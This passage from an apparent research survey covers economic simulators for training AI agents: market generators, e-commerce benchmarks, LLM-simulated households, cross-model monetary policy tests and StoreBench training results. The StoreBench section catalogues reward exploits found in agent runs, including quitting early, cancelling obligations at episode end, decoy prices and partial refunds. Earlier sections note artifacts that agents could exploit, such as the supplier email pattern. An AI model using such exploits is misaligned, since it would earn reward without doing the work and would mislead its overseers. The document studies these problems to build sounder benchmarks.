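But the reaction was too strong. The exponent β ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and in every case the 95% interval excluded 0.5. For the chipmaker AMD, the constant *Y* was 4 to 17 times the usual real-world value. For Electronic Arts, the only one of the five stocks missing from the training data, it was 24 to 100 times that value. The price never convincingly recovered after the orders stopped. With four of the five networks, AMD's price ended further from its starting point than it had been when the last order was executed.

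The missing recovery would affect what an agent learns in training. Suppose an agent has to buy ten shares, and each purchase raises the price by one cent. If the rise is permanent, the later purchases cost an extra 45 cents in total whether the agent takes a minute or a day, so it has no reason to wait. If the price recovers between purchases, waiting saves most of that money. In a replay, the agent's purchases don't change the price, so it has no reason to limit its orders.

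The generated markets also drifted when nobody intervened. In the AMD experiments, the average drift over a run ranged from a rise of 9 ticks to a fall of 251 ticks, depending on the network. An agent trained in the market with the largest fall could earn rewards just by betting that prices would drop.

Good scores on ordinary statistics did not reliably predict a realistic reaction. For Alphabet, models that matched the real distributions better also tended to have exponents closer to 0.5, but for Microsoft the relationship was reversed. A much simpler simulator replays real data and adds a hand-written price reaction that partly fades. It came closer to the usual size of impact for AMD than any of the networks, but its builders had to know the right reaction beforehand.

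Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute the failure to the networks' short memory. Most of the networks were trained on sequences of 500 messages, whereas a large purchase extends over 12,000 to 73,000, so by the end the starting price is no longer in the network's input. Versions with a 4,000-message memory also failed, but that is still far too short to settle the question. The experiments covered one month, one pace of trading and one order size, and the target values came from earlier studies of other data. An earlier test by other researchers, with ten small orders, found an exponent of 0.55, though it did not separate the traders' reaction from the mechanical effect. The result therefore applies to these networks, and a generator with a longer memory might pass.

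### What connects business simulations to real firms

Three business simulations from 2026 use much more commercial data than the vending shop in EcoGym. Teams at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba led or took part in all three.

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*, simulate a year in an online shop that holds no stock and orders each item from a supplier after a customer buys it. The catalog contains 98,843 real products from Alibaba's wholesale marketplace 1688, each with 365 days of recorded orders. Records of delivery problems determine how often suppliers run late or change their prices. The expected number of orders per hour is

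$$\lambda = D\,w\,r\,\ell\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\epsilon}$$

where *D* is the recorded demand for that day and *w* spreads it over the hours. The other factors adjust demand for the shop's rating (*r*), the age of the listing (ℓ) and the price *p* relative to a reference price.

When the shop charges the reference price, the last factor is 1 and the product's real order history has a large influence on sales. At any other price, sales also depend on ε, the price sensitivity. Suppose a product costs the shop half its reference price. If ε is 1.5, doubling the price raises profit by about 6%, but if ε is 3, it cuts profit by more than 60%. As with the drinks shop's two demand rules, a year of orders at nearly constant prices would be consistent with either value. The effect of ratings is also set by a fixed rule. A shop rated below 2.5 stars gets 10% of normal demand, and one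 rated 4.2 or higher gets 120%.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent run up to four shops for a year, with 6,886 products based on Alibaba's retail sites Taobao and Tmall. The products, return rates, ranges of monthly sales and holiday calendar come directly from the platform. The researchers built the price sensitivities, seasonal curves, reputation effects and supplier characteristics by hand after analyzing the platform's logs. Logs are better than nothing, but they can mislead. Sellers often cut prices on goods that aren't selling, so low prices can appear alongside low sales even if every price cut increased sales.

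MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench model competition between similar products differently. In MerchantBench, each listing has its own demand, so a second kind of electric fan doesn't take customers from the first. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that removed weak listings because it believed shoppers would move to the remaining ones, and they classify this belief as an error. In E-Commerce Bench, products in a category compete for a limited number of customers. In one case, limits on the category and the shop reduced a product's expected sales from 128 units to 9. Real shoppers probably do choose between two similar fans, but how much one fan's sales reduce the other's is an empirical question. An agent would learn different stocking policies from the two simulations.

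E-Commerce Bench also contains a few artifacts, which Fan and colleagues disclose. One simulated news item announces a shortage of raw materials, but the program never applies the planned cost increase, so an agent could learn to ignore such news. In every category, the honest suppliers have lower numbers in their email addresses than the fraudulent ones. The 18 language models tested contacted fraudulent suppliers about as often as they would by chance, so they apparently didn't notice this pattern. An agent trained over thousands of episodes would be more likely to find it, and would then look skilled at detecting fraud.

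*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses abroad. Its 965 supplier offers derive from Alibaba.com listings, its tariffs from the World Bank, and its seasonal patterns from official retail statistics. Its 60 competitors follow scripts. One type, for example, always aims for 95% of the median competing price, even if the agent repeatedly undercuts it. The researchers also adjusted Google Trends data to correlate with the simulation's hidden demand. Public evidence in the simulation reveals the ranking of opportunities almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.972), so an agent may learn to trust such evidence more than a real exporter should.

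Pan and colleagues tested whether sensible strategies earn more money in their simulator. A written strategy that used evidence about demand and costs finished with $144,069 on average, compared with $80,433 for buying only the cheapest products and $65,816 for buying blindly in bulk. The simulator therefore rewards what its designers consider good business more than it rewards these two crude shortcuts. The test can't show that real customers would reward the same strategies, because the designers also wrote the simulated customers' behavior.

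| Simulation | Taken from records | Constructed by the builders | Results compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MerchantBench | Products, daily orders, delivery problems | Formula for the effects of price, rating and listing age | Three novices and a rule-based program in the same simulation |
| E-Commerce Bench | Products, sales ranges, return rates, holidays | Price sensitivity, seasons, reputation, bargaining, fraud | Other language models in the same simulation |
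| Business Arena | Supplier offers, tariffs, retail seasons | Competitors, buyers' choices, adjusted search trends | Written strategies in the same simulation |

The last column contains no results from an actual business. In MerchantBench, the three novices finished with an average of about 218,000 yuan and the best language-model setup with about 59,000. This shows that people can find better policies for that simulation, but not that those policies would make money on 1688. A more useful test would be to find real shops that changed a price for reasons unrelated to demand, make the same change in the simulator, and compare sales. Alibaba is well placed to run this test because it operates the marketplaces that the product data came from.

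### Language models as households and workers

In E-Commerce Bench, a fixed program decides which offers a supplier accepts and at what price, and a language model only puts the decision into words. Fan and colleagues chose this design because a supplier played entirely by a language model would change its prices from run to run, and a persuasive agent could talk it into selling below its own minimum. Other researchers let language models make the economic decisions, hoping that models trained on human writing will behave more like people than formulas do.

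Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) built such an economy in *EconAgent*. Every month, a language model receives a household's age, job, income and savings, along with recent economic conditions, and decides how willing the household is to work and how much it spends. Ordinary code sets wages, prices and taxes. The simulated economy reproduced the Phillips curve (unemployment is high when wage growth is low) and Okun's law (unemployment is high when output growth is low). These are weak tests of whether the households behave realistically. Output in EconAgent is work done multiplied by productivity, so it falls when people stop working, whatever their reasons.

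In *LLM Economist* by Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), language models play up to 100 workers who choose how much to work. The workers' incomes and personal characteristics follow US census statistics. Another language model proposes tax rates and revises them after seeing the results. Its rates gave higher total welfare than a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The census data make the workers' starting incomes realistic, but the ranking of tax rates depends on how workers change their hours in response to taxes. The comparison with Saez's formula doesn't test that response against real workers.

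Experiments with human participants provide better evidence. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), the economist John Horton gave GPT-3 several classic decision problems, such as whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. The answers resembled the human results in direction, but the model may have remembered the experiments because they are famous. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues addressed this problem in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), which used GPT-4 to predict the effects found in 70 survey experiments with US participants. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. They were no worse for studies whose results were unpublished when the model was trained, so memory can't explain the whole success. The predicted effects were too large on average, which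 would distort any reward calculated by weighing a benefit against a cost. Most of the experiments measured how a message changed people's stated opinions, which is easier to predict from text than how a tax changes their working hours.

Simulated people also tend to be too similar to one another. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2023), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai asked simulated participants general-knowledge questions on which real people's guesses vary widely. With the more advanced models, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers came close to Americans' average attitudes toward social groups but varied too little. Small changes to the prompt altered the answers, as did repeating the same prompt a few months later.

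When simulated agents vary too little, a simulator can fail to show which option is better, even if the agents' average behavior is right. In the earlier split-rebate example, a simulator whose households all spend the same share of extra income shows no advantage in directing the money to those that would, in reality, spend most of it.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Validation Is the Central Challenge for Generative Social Simulation* that language models make agent-based models, which were already hard to validate, even harder to validate, because nobody can inspect the rule behind a simulated person's choice and the same prompt can give different results. They found that many studies judge simulations mainly by whether the behavior seems believable. Language models are trained to produce plausible text, so they can pass that test without reacting to a tax as people do.

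Some researchers test or train simulated people on data from real individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The simulated individuals matched the real people's survey answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. In economic games, such as deciding how much money to give a stranger, the comparable figure was only 0.66. For *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues trained a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models in almost every experiment.

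These studies answer part of the critique because they measure accuracy instead of judging believability. But they test one person at a time, usually in a short task with little money at stake. In a simulated economy, each household's choices change the wages and prices the others face, and small errors that most households share can accumulate over the years of an episode.

### What each kind of simulator has been tested against

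Inserting orders into generated markets and running experiments on simulated individuals come closest to testing whether a simulator is suitable for producing rewards, because both measure the response to a change the experimenter makes. The generated markets reacted to the inserted orders by the wrong amount, and the experiments on individuals leave out the interactions that make up an economy.

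| Kind of simulator | Test against recorded patterns | Test of responses to actions |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed order book | Exact by construction | Other traders never respond |
| Scripted traders in ABIDES | Fat tails match, but return correlations and daily volume don't | None in *Get Real* |
| Neural order-book generators | Close on many statistics, with errors that grow over time | Impact too large, with no convincing recovery |
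| The three business simulations | Records supply many of the inputs | Only inside the simulation |
| Economies of language models | Two broad macroeconomic relationships in EconAgent | Comparison with a theoretical tax formula in LLM Economist |
| Language models as individuals | Averages often close, variety too small | Direction of experimental effects often right, size too large |

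## Policies optimized in one macroeconomic model and scored in others

Measured responses to economic policy are scarce, so researchers can use the many differing models of the economy to test a policy. A researcher optimizes the policy in model A, freezes it, and measures its reward in models B and C, each of which stands in for the real economy. A policy that earns its reward from a peculiarity of A will usually do worse in models without that peculiarity. The simulation lemma guarantees similar rewards only when models are close to each other, and rival macroeconomic models often aren't. Central-bank researchers have run versions of this test for decades, mostly on short written rules for setting interest rates.

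### Three models of the same economy

In *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, Levin and Williams (2003) compared three models of the US economy that differ mainly in how people form expectations. In the forward-looking model, inflation and output depend on what people expect and on current shocks. In the backward-looking model, by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson, inflation and output depend only on the past, and a change in the interest rate takes several years to have its full effect. In the third model, a mix of the two, people look ahead, but their spending depends partly on habit and inflation adjusts slowly.

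The interest-rate rules have three coefficients:

$$i_t=\rho\, i_{t-1}+(1-\rho)\,\bar\pi_t+\alpha\,\bar\pi_t+\beta\, y_t$$

Here *i* is the interest rate, $\bar\pi$ average inflation over four quarters, and *y* the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. The coefficient ρ controls smoothing. When it is high, the central bank moves gradually and keeps moving in the same direction. The loss to minimize is

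$$L=\mathrm{Var}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(y)+\varphi\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta i)$$

and its negative could serve as a training reward. Levin and Williams searched for the best coefficients in each model and then computed the loss in the other two. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the losses exceeded the lowest attainable in each model by these percentages:

| Rule optimized for | ρ | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
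|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 1.5 | 4% | 48% | Unstable |
| Mixed model | 0.9 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 0.1 | 50% | 32% | 1% |

For comparison, the actual US loss was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. Levin and Williams would accept an increase of 25% or even 50%, but not much more than 100%.

The first rule fails because it relies on people's foresight. With ρ at 1.5, the interest rate would grow by half every quarter if nothing offset it. In the forward-looking model, people see a small increase and expect more to follow, so they cut spending at once and the bank needs to do little more. In the backward-looking model, nobody reacts to what the bank will do later. By the time output and inflation respond, the rate has moved much too far, and the swings grow without limit.

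### Simple rules and finely tuned rules

*Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998), an earlier comparison of four models, gave a more reassuring result. It studied rules that set the change in the interest rate according to the output gap and the past year's inflation (equivalent to ρ = 1). In every model, these rules did about as well as rules with more variables and lags. A simple rule optimized in one model also came very close to the best results in the other three, whereas the complicated rules typically did poorly outside the model they were optimized in.

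Extra coefficients let a rule fit the timing of one model's responses. For example, if output always peaks three quarters after a rate cut, a rule can use last year's figures to cancel the effect in advance, but the same rule will act at the wrong time in a model where the peak comes after six quarters. When Levin and Williams chose rules for all three of their models at once, going from three coefficients to six barely improved the results unless the central bank ignored output.

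But a simple rule can still fail to transfer. All four models in the 1998 study assume that people have rational expectations. In the backward-looking model, by contrast, rules with ρ near 1 generally cause instability, even if they have only three coefficients.

The Macroeconomic Model Data Base, started by the economist Volker Wieland and colleagues, made cross-model tests much easier by letting users replace the interest-rate rule in one model after another. Version 3.0 has 128 models, according to an announcement by IMFS, the Frankfurt institute that runs the database (*New version of "Macroeconomic Model Data Base" now offers more than 120 models*). *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models* (Taylor and Wieland, 2009) used an early version to compare John Taylor's 1993 model with two newer DSGE models.

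They converted each increase in loss into the increase in the standard deviation of inflation, in percentage points, that would be equally bad. The table shows this extra volatility for Taylor's model and the Smets–Wouters model, compared with the best rule with the same number of coefficients. The two-coefficient rules respond to inflation and the output gap, the three-coefficient rules add last quarter's interest rate, and the four-coefficient rules also add last quarter's output gap.

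| Coefficients | Taylor's rule in the Smets–Wouters model | Smets–Wouters rule in Taylor's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 5.41 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 7.18 | 2.71 |

The best four-coefficient rule in the Smets–Wouters model responds almost entirely to the change in the output gap, while the best one in Taylor's model responds to its level. The models also define the gap differently: Taylor's measures it from a steady trend, and Smets–Wouters from a level that moves with some of the shocks. An agent may therefore need to respond differently to an observation that has the same name in both simulators.

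The two-coefficient rules transfer well partly because they depend less on the details of any one model. In the Smets–Wouters model, the two-coefficient rule optimized in Taylor's model scores 1.53 points worse than the best four-coefficient rule, while the four-coefficient rule optimized in Taylor's model scores 7.18 points worse. In the other direction, the gaps are 2.64 points for the two-coefficient rule and 2.71 for the four-coefficient rule, so the simpler rule has almost no advantage.

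The three models in the study responded in nearly the same way to an unexpected interest-rate increase. Under one common rule, a shock of one percentage point lowered output by at most about 0.28%. The models differed in their other shocks and in how the economy responded to them, and these differences were enough to make their best rules incompatible. A simulator can therefore reproduce the measured effect of a rate increase and still give a central-bank agent the wrong rewards.

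Whether a rule transfers also depends on the reward. If the central bank cares about inflation and steady interest rates but not about output, Levin and Williams found no rule that worked well in all three of their models. In the backward-looking model, interest rates affect inflation only through output, so the bank must react strongly to the output gap. That reaction makes inflation less stable in the other two models. Taylor and Wieland found the opposite. With no weight on output, every rule transferred with a penalty of at most 0.9 points, and the longer rules failed only when output mattered. But their models all have forward-looking people, so they did not include the conflict Levin and Williams found.

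A rule optimized in one model sometimes performs well in others. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, optimized rules in five models. With output weighted a third as heavily as inflation, a rule from one model had a loss 831% above that of a well-fitted simple rule in another, while the loss of a rule from Taylor's model was never more than 22% above that benchmark in any model. Each rule was the best of its kind in its own model, so this difference appeared only when they were scored in other models.

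### Rules found by reinforcement learning

A neural network has far more parameters than any of these rules, so it can fit one model's quirks even more closely. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, estimated two small models of the US economy on data from 1987 to 2007, one with linear equations and one with neural networks. They then trained central bank policies, some of them linear rules and others neural networks, to keep inflation near 2% and the output gap near zero.

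They tested the policies in two ways. In a historical replay, they reran those twenty years under a different rule, using the shocks that each estimated economy implied. In the second test, they put the linear rules into 11 models from the Macroeconomic Model Data Base and solved each model again for every rule, so in models with forward-looking households, expectations adapted to that rule. The table shows results for policies trained in the neural-network economy.

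| Policy | Loss in the replay | Variance of inflation and output in 11 models (Taylor rule = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual US interest rates | 1.91 | – |
| Taylor rule | 7.36 | 1.00 |
| Learned linear rule, current data | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Learned linear rule, current and previous quarter | 1.24 | 0.81 |
| Learned neural network, current data | 1.04 | Not tested |

Of the two learned linear rules, the one that did slightly better in the replay was worse than the Taylor rule in the 11 models, while the other was better than the Taylor rule. This second rule's advantage was uneven, as its average was 0.74 in the eight newer models and 1.00 in the three older ones.

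The replay uses real history, but its results depend heavily on the simulator. In the linear economy, the Taylor rule had a loss of 1.96 over the same period, rather than 7.36. The neural-network economy fits the data better, but in it, higher interest rates raise inflation when output is below its sustainable level. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this comes from the 1990s, when output recovered while inflation fell. If this effect is an artifact of the simulator, it may explain why the first learned rule raises the interest rate by only 1.35 points for each point of inflation, compared with 1.5 in the Taylor rule. In the 11 models, inflation varied 54% more under this learned rule than under the Taylor rule.

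The neural-network policies had the lowest losses in training but could not be tested, because the standard versions of the 11 models accept only linear rules. Testing these policies requires models that researchers can solve or simulate with nonlinear rules.

Some newer studies don't include a second model. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (2025) trains and scores nine learning methods in one model estimated from Federal Reserve data. The researchers acknowledge that this mainly measures how well each method optimizes known dynamics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Khundadze and Semmler (2025) trained a joint budget and interest-rate policy in a model of the euro area with a northern and a southern bloc. Their policy matched or beat a conventional planning method on average and coped better with shocks that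 hit the two blocs differently. This is useful evidence about shocks, but the test doesn't vary how households and firms behave. Dubey and colleagues plan to test a language model across different economic models.

### Training on several models

Researchers who have several models can also use them during training. The two demand rules that fit the shop's history show how this changes the result. Each bottle costs the shop €1, and at a price of €*p* customers want either 60 − 20*p* or 36 − 8*p* bottles a day.

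| Price | Profit under 60 − 20*p* | Profit under 36 − 8*p* | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2.00 | €20.00 | €20.00 | €20.00 | €20.00 |
| €2.25 | €18.75 | €22.50 | €20.63 | €18.75 |
| €2.75 | €8.75 | €24.50 | €16.63 | €8.75 |

The best price is €2.00 under the first rule and €2.75 under the second. A price of €2.25 gives the best average result across the two rules, though it isn't the best under either one.

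To train on the average, the builder gives each model *m* a weight $w_m$ and maximizes

$$\sum_m w_m J_m(\pi)$$

where $J_m(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward in that model. At each reset, the program picks a model with probability $w_m$, runs an episode and updates the same policy. With GRPO, each group of runs should come from a single model, since otherwise a run could get credit just for landing in an easy one.

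Averaging across models worked well for interest-rate rules. Levin and Williams found a rule with ρ = 0.6 whose losses were 26%, 15% and 12% above the lowest attainable in the forward-looking, mixed and backward-looking models. Taylor and Wieland averaged over their three models, and the resulting four-coefficient rule had a penalty of 0.47 points in the Smets–Wouters model, compared with 7.18 for the rule tuned to Taylor's model. In Taylor's model, the averaged rule had a penalty of 1.28 points.

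A more cautious builder maximizes the policy's lowest reward across the models, $\min_m J_m(\pi)$. During training, the program scores the current policy in every model, finds the model where its reward is lowest, and updates the policy to do better there. It then scores the policy in every model again, because a different model may now give the lowest reward. In the shop, this leads to a price of €2.00.

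The worst case can be a poor guide if some models are harder than others. The lowest attainable loss is 19.5 in the mixed model but 11.3 in the backward-looking model. When Levin and Williams minimized the largest loss, it fell from 22.5 under the averaged rule to 21.5, but the loss in the backward-looking model rose from 12.7 to 21.5. Subtracting each model's lowest attainable loss before comparing losses would reduce this problem. In the shop, the corresponding calculation gives €2.25, because that price always earns within €2 of what the best price in the table earns.

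Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought a different worst-case method, robust control, into macroeconomics. It starts from one model and adds an imaginary adversary that changes the probabilities of shocks. In a simplified form, the policy solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_Q\ \big\{\,E_Q[R(\pi)]+\theta\, D(Q\,\|\,P)\,\big\}$$

where *R* is the total reward, *P* holds the model's probabilities, *Q* the adversary's, and *D* measures the distance between them. The charge θ keeps the adversary close to the original model. A builder who distrusts the model chooses a small θ, which makes large changes cheap.

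Suppose a model gives a bad year a 10% chance. Policy A earns 10 in a normal year and loses 10 in a bad one, for an average of 8. Policy B earns 7 in a normal year and 5 in a bad one, for an average of 6.8. If the adversary raises the chance of a bad year to 20%, A's average falls to 6 and B's to 6.6, so B is the cautious choice.

The weakness of this method, as Sargent himself pointed out, is that the altered shocks still pass through the same equations. The adversary can make bad years more frequent, but it can't turn forward-looking households into backward-looking ones. Making a policy robust around one model can even make it perform worse in others. Levin and Williams cite work by Marc Giannoni, who looked for rules that would withstand errors in the forward-looking model's parameters. These rules smoothed interest rates even more than that model's best rule did, and rules that smooth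 this much are unstable in the backward-looking model.

Parameter randomization keeps the equations and varies the numbers in them. The builder chooses a range for each uncertain parameter, and the program draws new values at every reset, runs an episode and updates the policy. Training thus maximizes the policy's average reward over many versions of one model. If the policy has memory, it may also learn to infer which version it is in. In the shop, such a policy could charge €2.25 on the first day, then switch to €2.00 if it sold 15 bottles or to €2.75 if it sold 18.

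This inference can be wrong if the training set did not include the true version. If demand has changed to 24 − 4*p*, the shop also sells 15 bottles at €2.25. The policy then cuts the price to €2.00, and the shop's daily profit falls from €18.75 to €16, although a price of €3.50 would earn €25.

Macroeconomic results suggest that varying a model's parameters is often not enough. In *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005) found that a simple rule for stabilizing wage inflation worked well across uncertain parameter values. But the best policy was very sensitive to the equations used to represent wage contracts. Randomization would therefore have to vary the type of contract as well as the parameters within each type.

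### When the models share an omission

Agreement among models is weak evidence if they all leave out the same thing. The four models of 1998 all supported rules with ρ = 1, but a single backward-looking model showed how much that result depended on rational expectations. Levin and Williams also assume that the central bank observes the output gap without error. Orphanides and Wieland (2012), in *Complexity and Monetary Policy*, documented substantial errors in estimates of the euro area's gap. If every simulator gives the agent the exact output gap, comparing results across them will not penalize a policy for relying on it too much.

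There can also be less independent evidence than the number of models suggests. Of the 11 models that Hinterlang and Tänzer used, two build directly on the Smets–Wouters model, which is itself one of the 11. If that model misrepresents how firms set wages, the other two may well do the same.

Worst-case training is especially sensitive to the list of models. Suppose the shopkeeper adds a third demand rule, 90 − 40*p*, in case a competitor opens next door. The price with the best worst-case result falls from €2.00 to about €1.69, however unlikely the competitor is. With averaging, the shopkeeper could give the new rule a small weight.

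One precaution is to keep some models out of training. Levin and Williams scored their averaged rules in five further models, and with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5 the losses were 5 to 52% above the best attainable. That is a fairly good result, though all five models include some forward-looking behavior. A more demanding test would use a model with a different structure, such as Mark I+, in which production collapses once the interest rate passes a threshold. The 11 models Hinterlang and Tänzer compared were linear or linearized, so they could not be used to test whether a rule would cause such a collapse.

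## Experiments that train language models on simulated economic rewards

Researchers have now trained language models on rewards from simulated shops, markets and economies, one of the uses that Han and colleagues propose for economic world models. When a model's score rises after such training, the gain may be limited to the tasks used in training, or it may extend to new tasks in the same simulator or even to a different simulator, where customers and rivals follow other rules. Most experiments so far test new tasks in the same simulator.

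### The store in StoreBench

*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) puts a language model in charge of a fictional online clothing store. The store runs on Medusa, an open-source shop system that real merchants can use, and starts with 18 months of invented history, including 3,320 orders and about 2,500 customers. The model ships orders, refunds returns, sets prices and buys stock from 40 suppliers that differ in price, speed and reliability. Time moves in 12-hour windows, and most tasks allow 11 to 20 tool calls per window, so reading a sales report uses a call that could have shipped an order.

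A hidden formula generates demand from each product's popularity, price, season and availability, among other factors. Scripted events disturb the market. The platform announces some, the trade press hints at others, and a few show up only in the store's own sales. Eleven tasks last 30 to 45 days, with events such as the failure of the largest supplier or a sudden fall in demand, and a twelfth task lasts a year.

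The reward for an episode is

$$R=0.7\,\text{business}+0.2\,\text{reliability}+0.1\,\text{continuity}$$

Reliability is the average of two shares, orders shipped on time and returns handled. Continuity is the share of windows in which the model was present. Business measures the growth of the store's net assets, Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{business}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\Delta-z}{s}\right)$$

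Raghuvanshi and colleagues set *z* and *s* by running scripted policies in every task. One script, the "absentee", lets time pass without acting, and its growth is *z*. Other scripts ship everything without making any decisions, follow a clerk's checklist, or set priorities like an experienced manager ("smart-triage"). The difference in growth between the best script and the absentee is *s*.

Suppose the absentee's store loses $5,000 and the best script's store gains $15,000, so *s* is $20,000. A model whose store gains $5,000 then scores 0.5 on business. If it also ships 90% of orders on time, handles 70% of returns and attends every window, its reward is 0.35 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.61. Under this definition, the best script would score at least 0.8 if it attends every window, but Smart-triage averages 0.764, so the scale actually used is apparently wider than the one described.

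A model passes a task if its reward exceeds a threshold set between the rewards of the two best honest scripts. This threshold ranges from 0.43 to 0.76 across tasks. The calibration also checks that scripts with some judgment earn clearly more than the script that ships everything. The developers changed one draft task that failed this check. Like the written strategies in Business Arena, these scripts don't test how real customers would respond.

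### What the exploits paid

Before settling on the reward, Raghuvanshi and colleagues examined 756 earlier runs and searched the code for ways to score well without running the store well. They found seven exploits and two bugs that penalized honest refunds.

| Exploit | What it paid before the fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting early | Leaving after 5 of 60 windows earned full continuity | Missed windows count as absence |
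| Letting the platform ship late orders | One punctual shipment could carry the whole on-time score | Platform shipments count against the store |
| Canceling at the end | Open orders vanished without fines; 478 runs shed at least five obligations this way | A final settlement enforces everything due |
| Relisting products | Republishing skipped the fee and the cap on listings; 38 runs gained 201 free listings | Every route charges the fee and applies the cap |
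| Decoy prices | Cheap sold-out sizes raised demand for expensive ones | Demand depends only on sizes in stock |
| Partial refunds | Refunding about 80% earned full credit | Credit rises with the share refunded |
| Refunds before payment | Refunding an unsettled sale created spendable cash | The refund reduces the pending payment |

The decoy exploit is a typical simulator artifact. The demand formula used the median price of all sizes of a garment. If a shirt's small and medium sizes were sold out and priced at $5, while the large was in stock at $60, the median was $5. Simulated customers then bought the large as if it cost $5, but paid $60.

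Quitting early raised the reward by much less, about 0.09, because continuity has a weight of only 0.1. But even a small bonus for quitting can steer GRPO when the runs otherwise score alike. Many of the 478 runs with free cancellations may have fallen behind on shipping without any intent to exploit the reward, but the old reward would still have taught a model that falling behind is harmless.

Each fix now has an automatic test, and a scripted "exploiter" tries every known exploit whenever the developers recalibrate. The exploiter scores 0.04 on average, against 0.46 for the script that ships everything. These checks cover only the known exploits. As a partial check for others, the developers ran 300 episodes of random search and 300 of hill climbing on one task. These reached rewards of 0.21 and 0.40, below the 0.72 needed to pass.

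### What the model learned in the store

The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, with GRPO on five separate tasks of 7 to 15 days. At first the model learned nothing, because it almost always lost money and so got a business score of 0 in nearly every run. GRPO learns by comparing runs in a group, and these runs were too similar. After four steps, the team let the business score fall as low as −2 during training. On the invented scale above, losing $10,000 then scores −0.25 and losing $30,000 scores −1.25, so the model can learn to reduce its losses before it learns to make a profit.

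Over 36 steps and 1,080 episodes, the official reward on the training tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.61. On the eleven 30- to 45-day tasks, which the model had not trained on, the average reward rose from 0.136 to 0.373, and the share of profitable episodes rose from 3% to 72%. The improvement appeared in 31 of 33 combinations of task and random seed, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The trained model still performed poorly, passing only 3 of 99 episodes. On two tasks it beat the script that ships everything, but it never beat the checklist.

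Most of what the trained model learned was routine. It shipped 89% of orders on time, up from 65%, and successful returns rose from 16% to 45%. Reliability and continuity account for only about a third of the gain in reward, so by the formula, the business score must have risen from almost nothing to about 0.24. Yet the model hardly changed prices and bought less stock than before. It could earn more without better commercial judgment because late orders and ignored returns cost the store money. Part of the gain also came from working faster. The test software stopped every episode after 150 turns, by which point the untrained model had reached window 33 on average and the trained one window 47.

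The short training tasks may have discouraged restocking. Stock left at the end of an episode counts only at its salvage value, and supplier orders take time to arrive and sell. A store can do well in a 7-day episode by selling what is already on the shelf, but in a 45-day episode that stock runs out. Raghuvanshi and colleagues note a similar problem when the reward is cash flow, because a learner that discounts later rewards then has an incentive to sell its stock and never replace it.

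The new tasks also used the same catalog, hidden market and three random seeds as the old ones, so the model could have benefited from learning which products sell in this particular store. The experiment was a single training run, and the developers adjusted its settings by hand along the way. By the end, the model was writing 19% of its messages in an emphatic and sometimes garbled style, and in 8 of the 99 test episodes it stopped acting after about twelve windows. All three researchers work at AfterQuery, the company that made StoreBench. AfterQuery keeps the simulation engine private, so outsiders can't repeat the run.

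Combined rewards generally need to be broken down by component. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), for example, describes bargaining agents whose reward includes both the gains they capture from a deal and the share of their messages that contain a valid tool call. The total can rise because a model formats its messages better, even if it bargains no better.

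### Delayed losses at a produce wholesaler

Another business simulation delays the main costs of a bad decision by weeks. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), a language model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Restaurants that receive short deliveries gradually order less, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls lose the wholesaler two-thirds of the restaurants' business. The model can cover shortfalls with emergency purchases at about two and a half times the wholesale price. The researchers fitted walk-in demand to public retail data and wrote their own rule for how the wholesaler loses restaurants.

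Two simple training methods failed. One rewarded a model for restocking individual products well. Its daily scores rose, but profit over the quarter fell because the products share delivery fees and cash. The other trained a model to imitate 44 profitable runs by stronger models. In 17 of 24 tests, that model broke down before the end of the quarter, mostly because it produced malformed or overlong output.

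Bansal and colleagues settled on a method that uses resets. The program restores the simulation to its state on a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an old run by a stronger model. Qwen3.8-27B then plays the rest of the quarter four times, with the same random events each time. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final profit beats the old run's and 0 otherwise.

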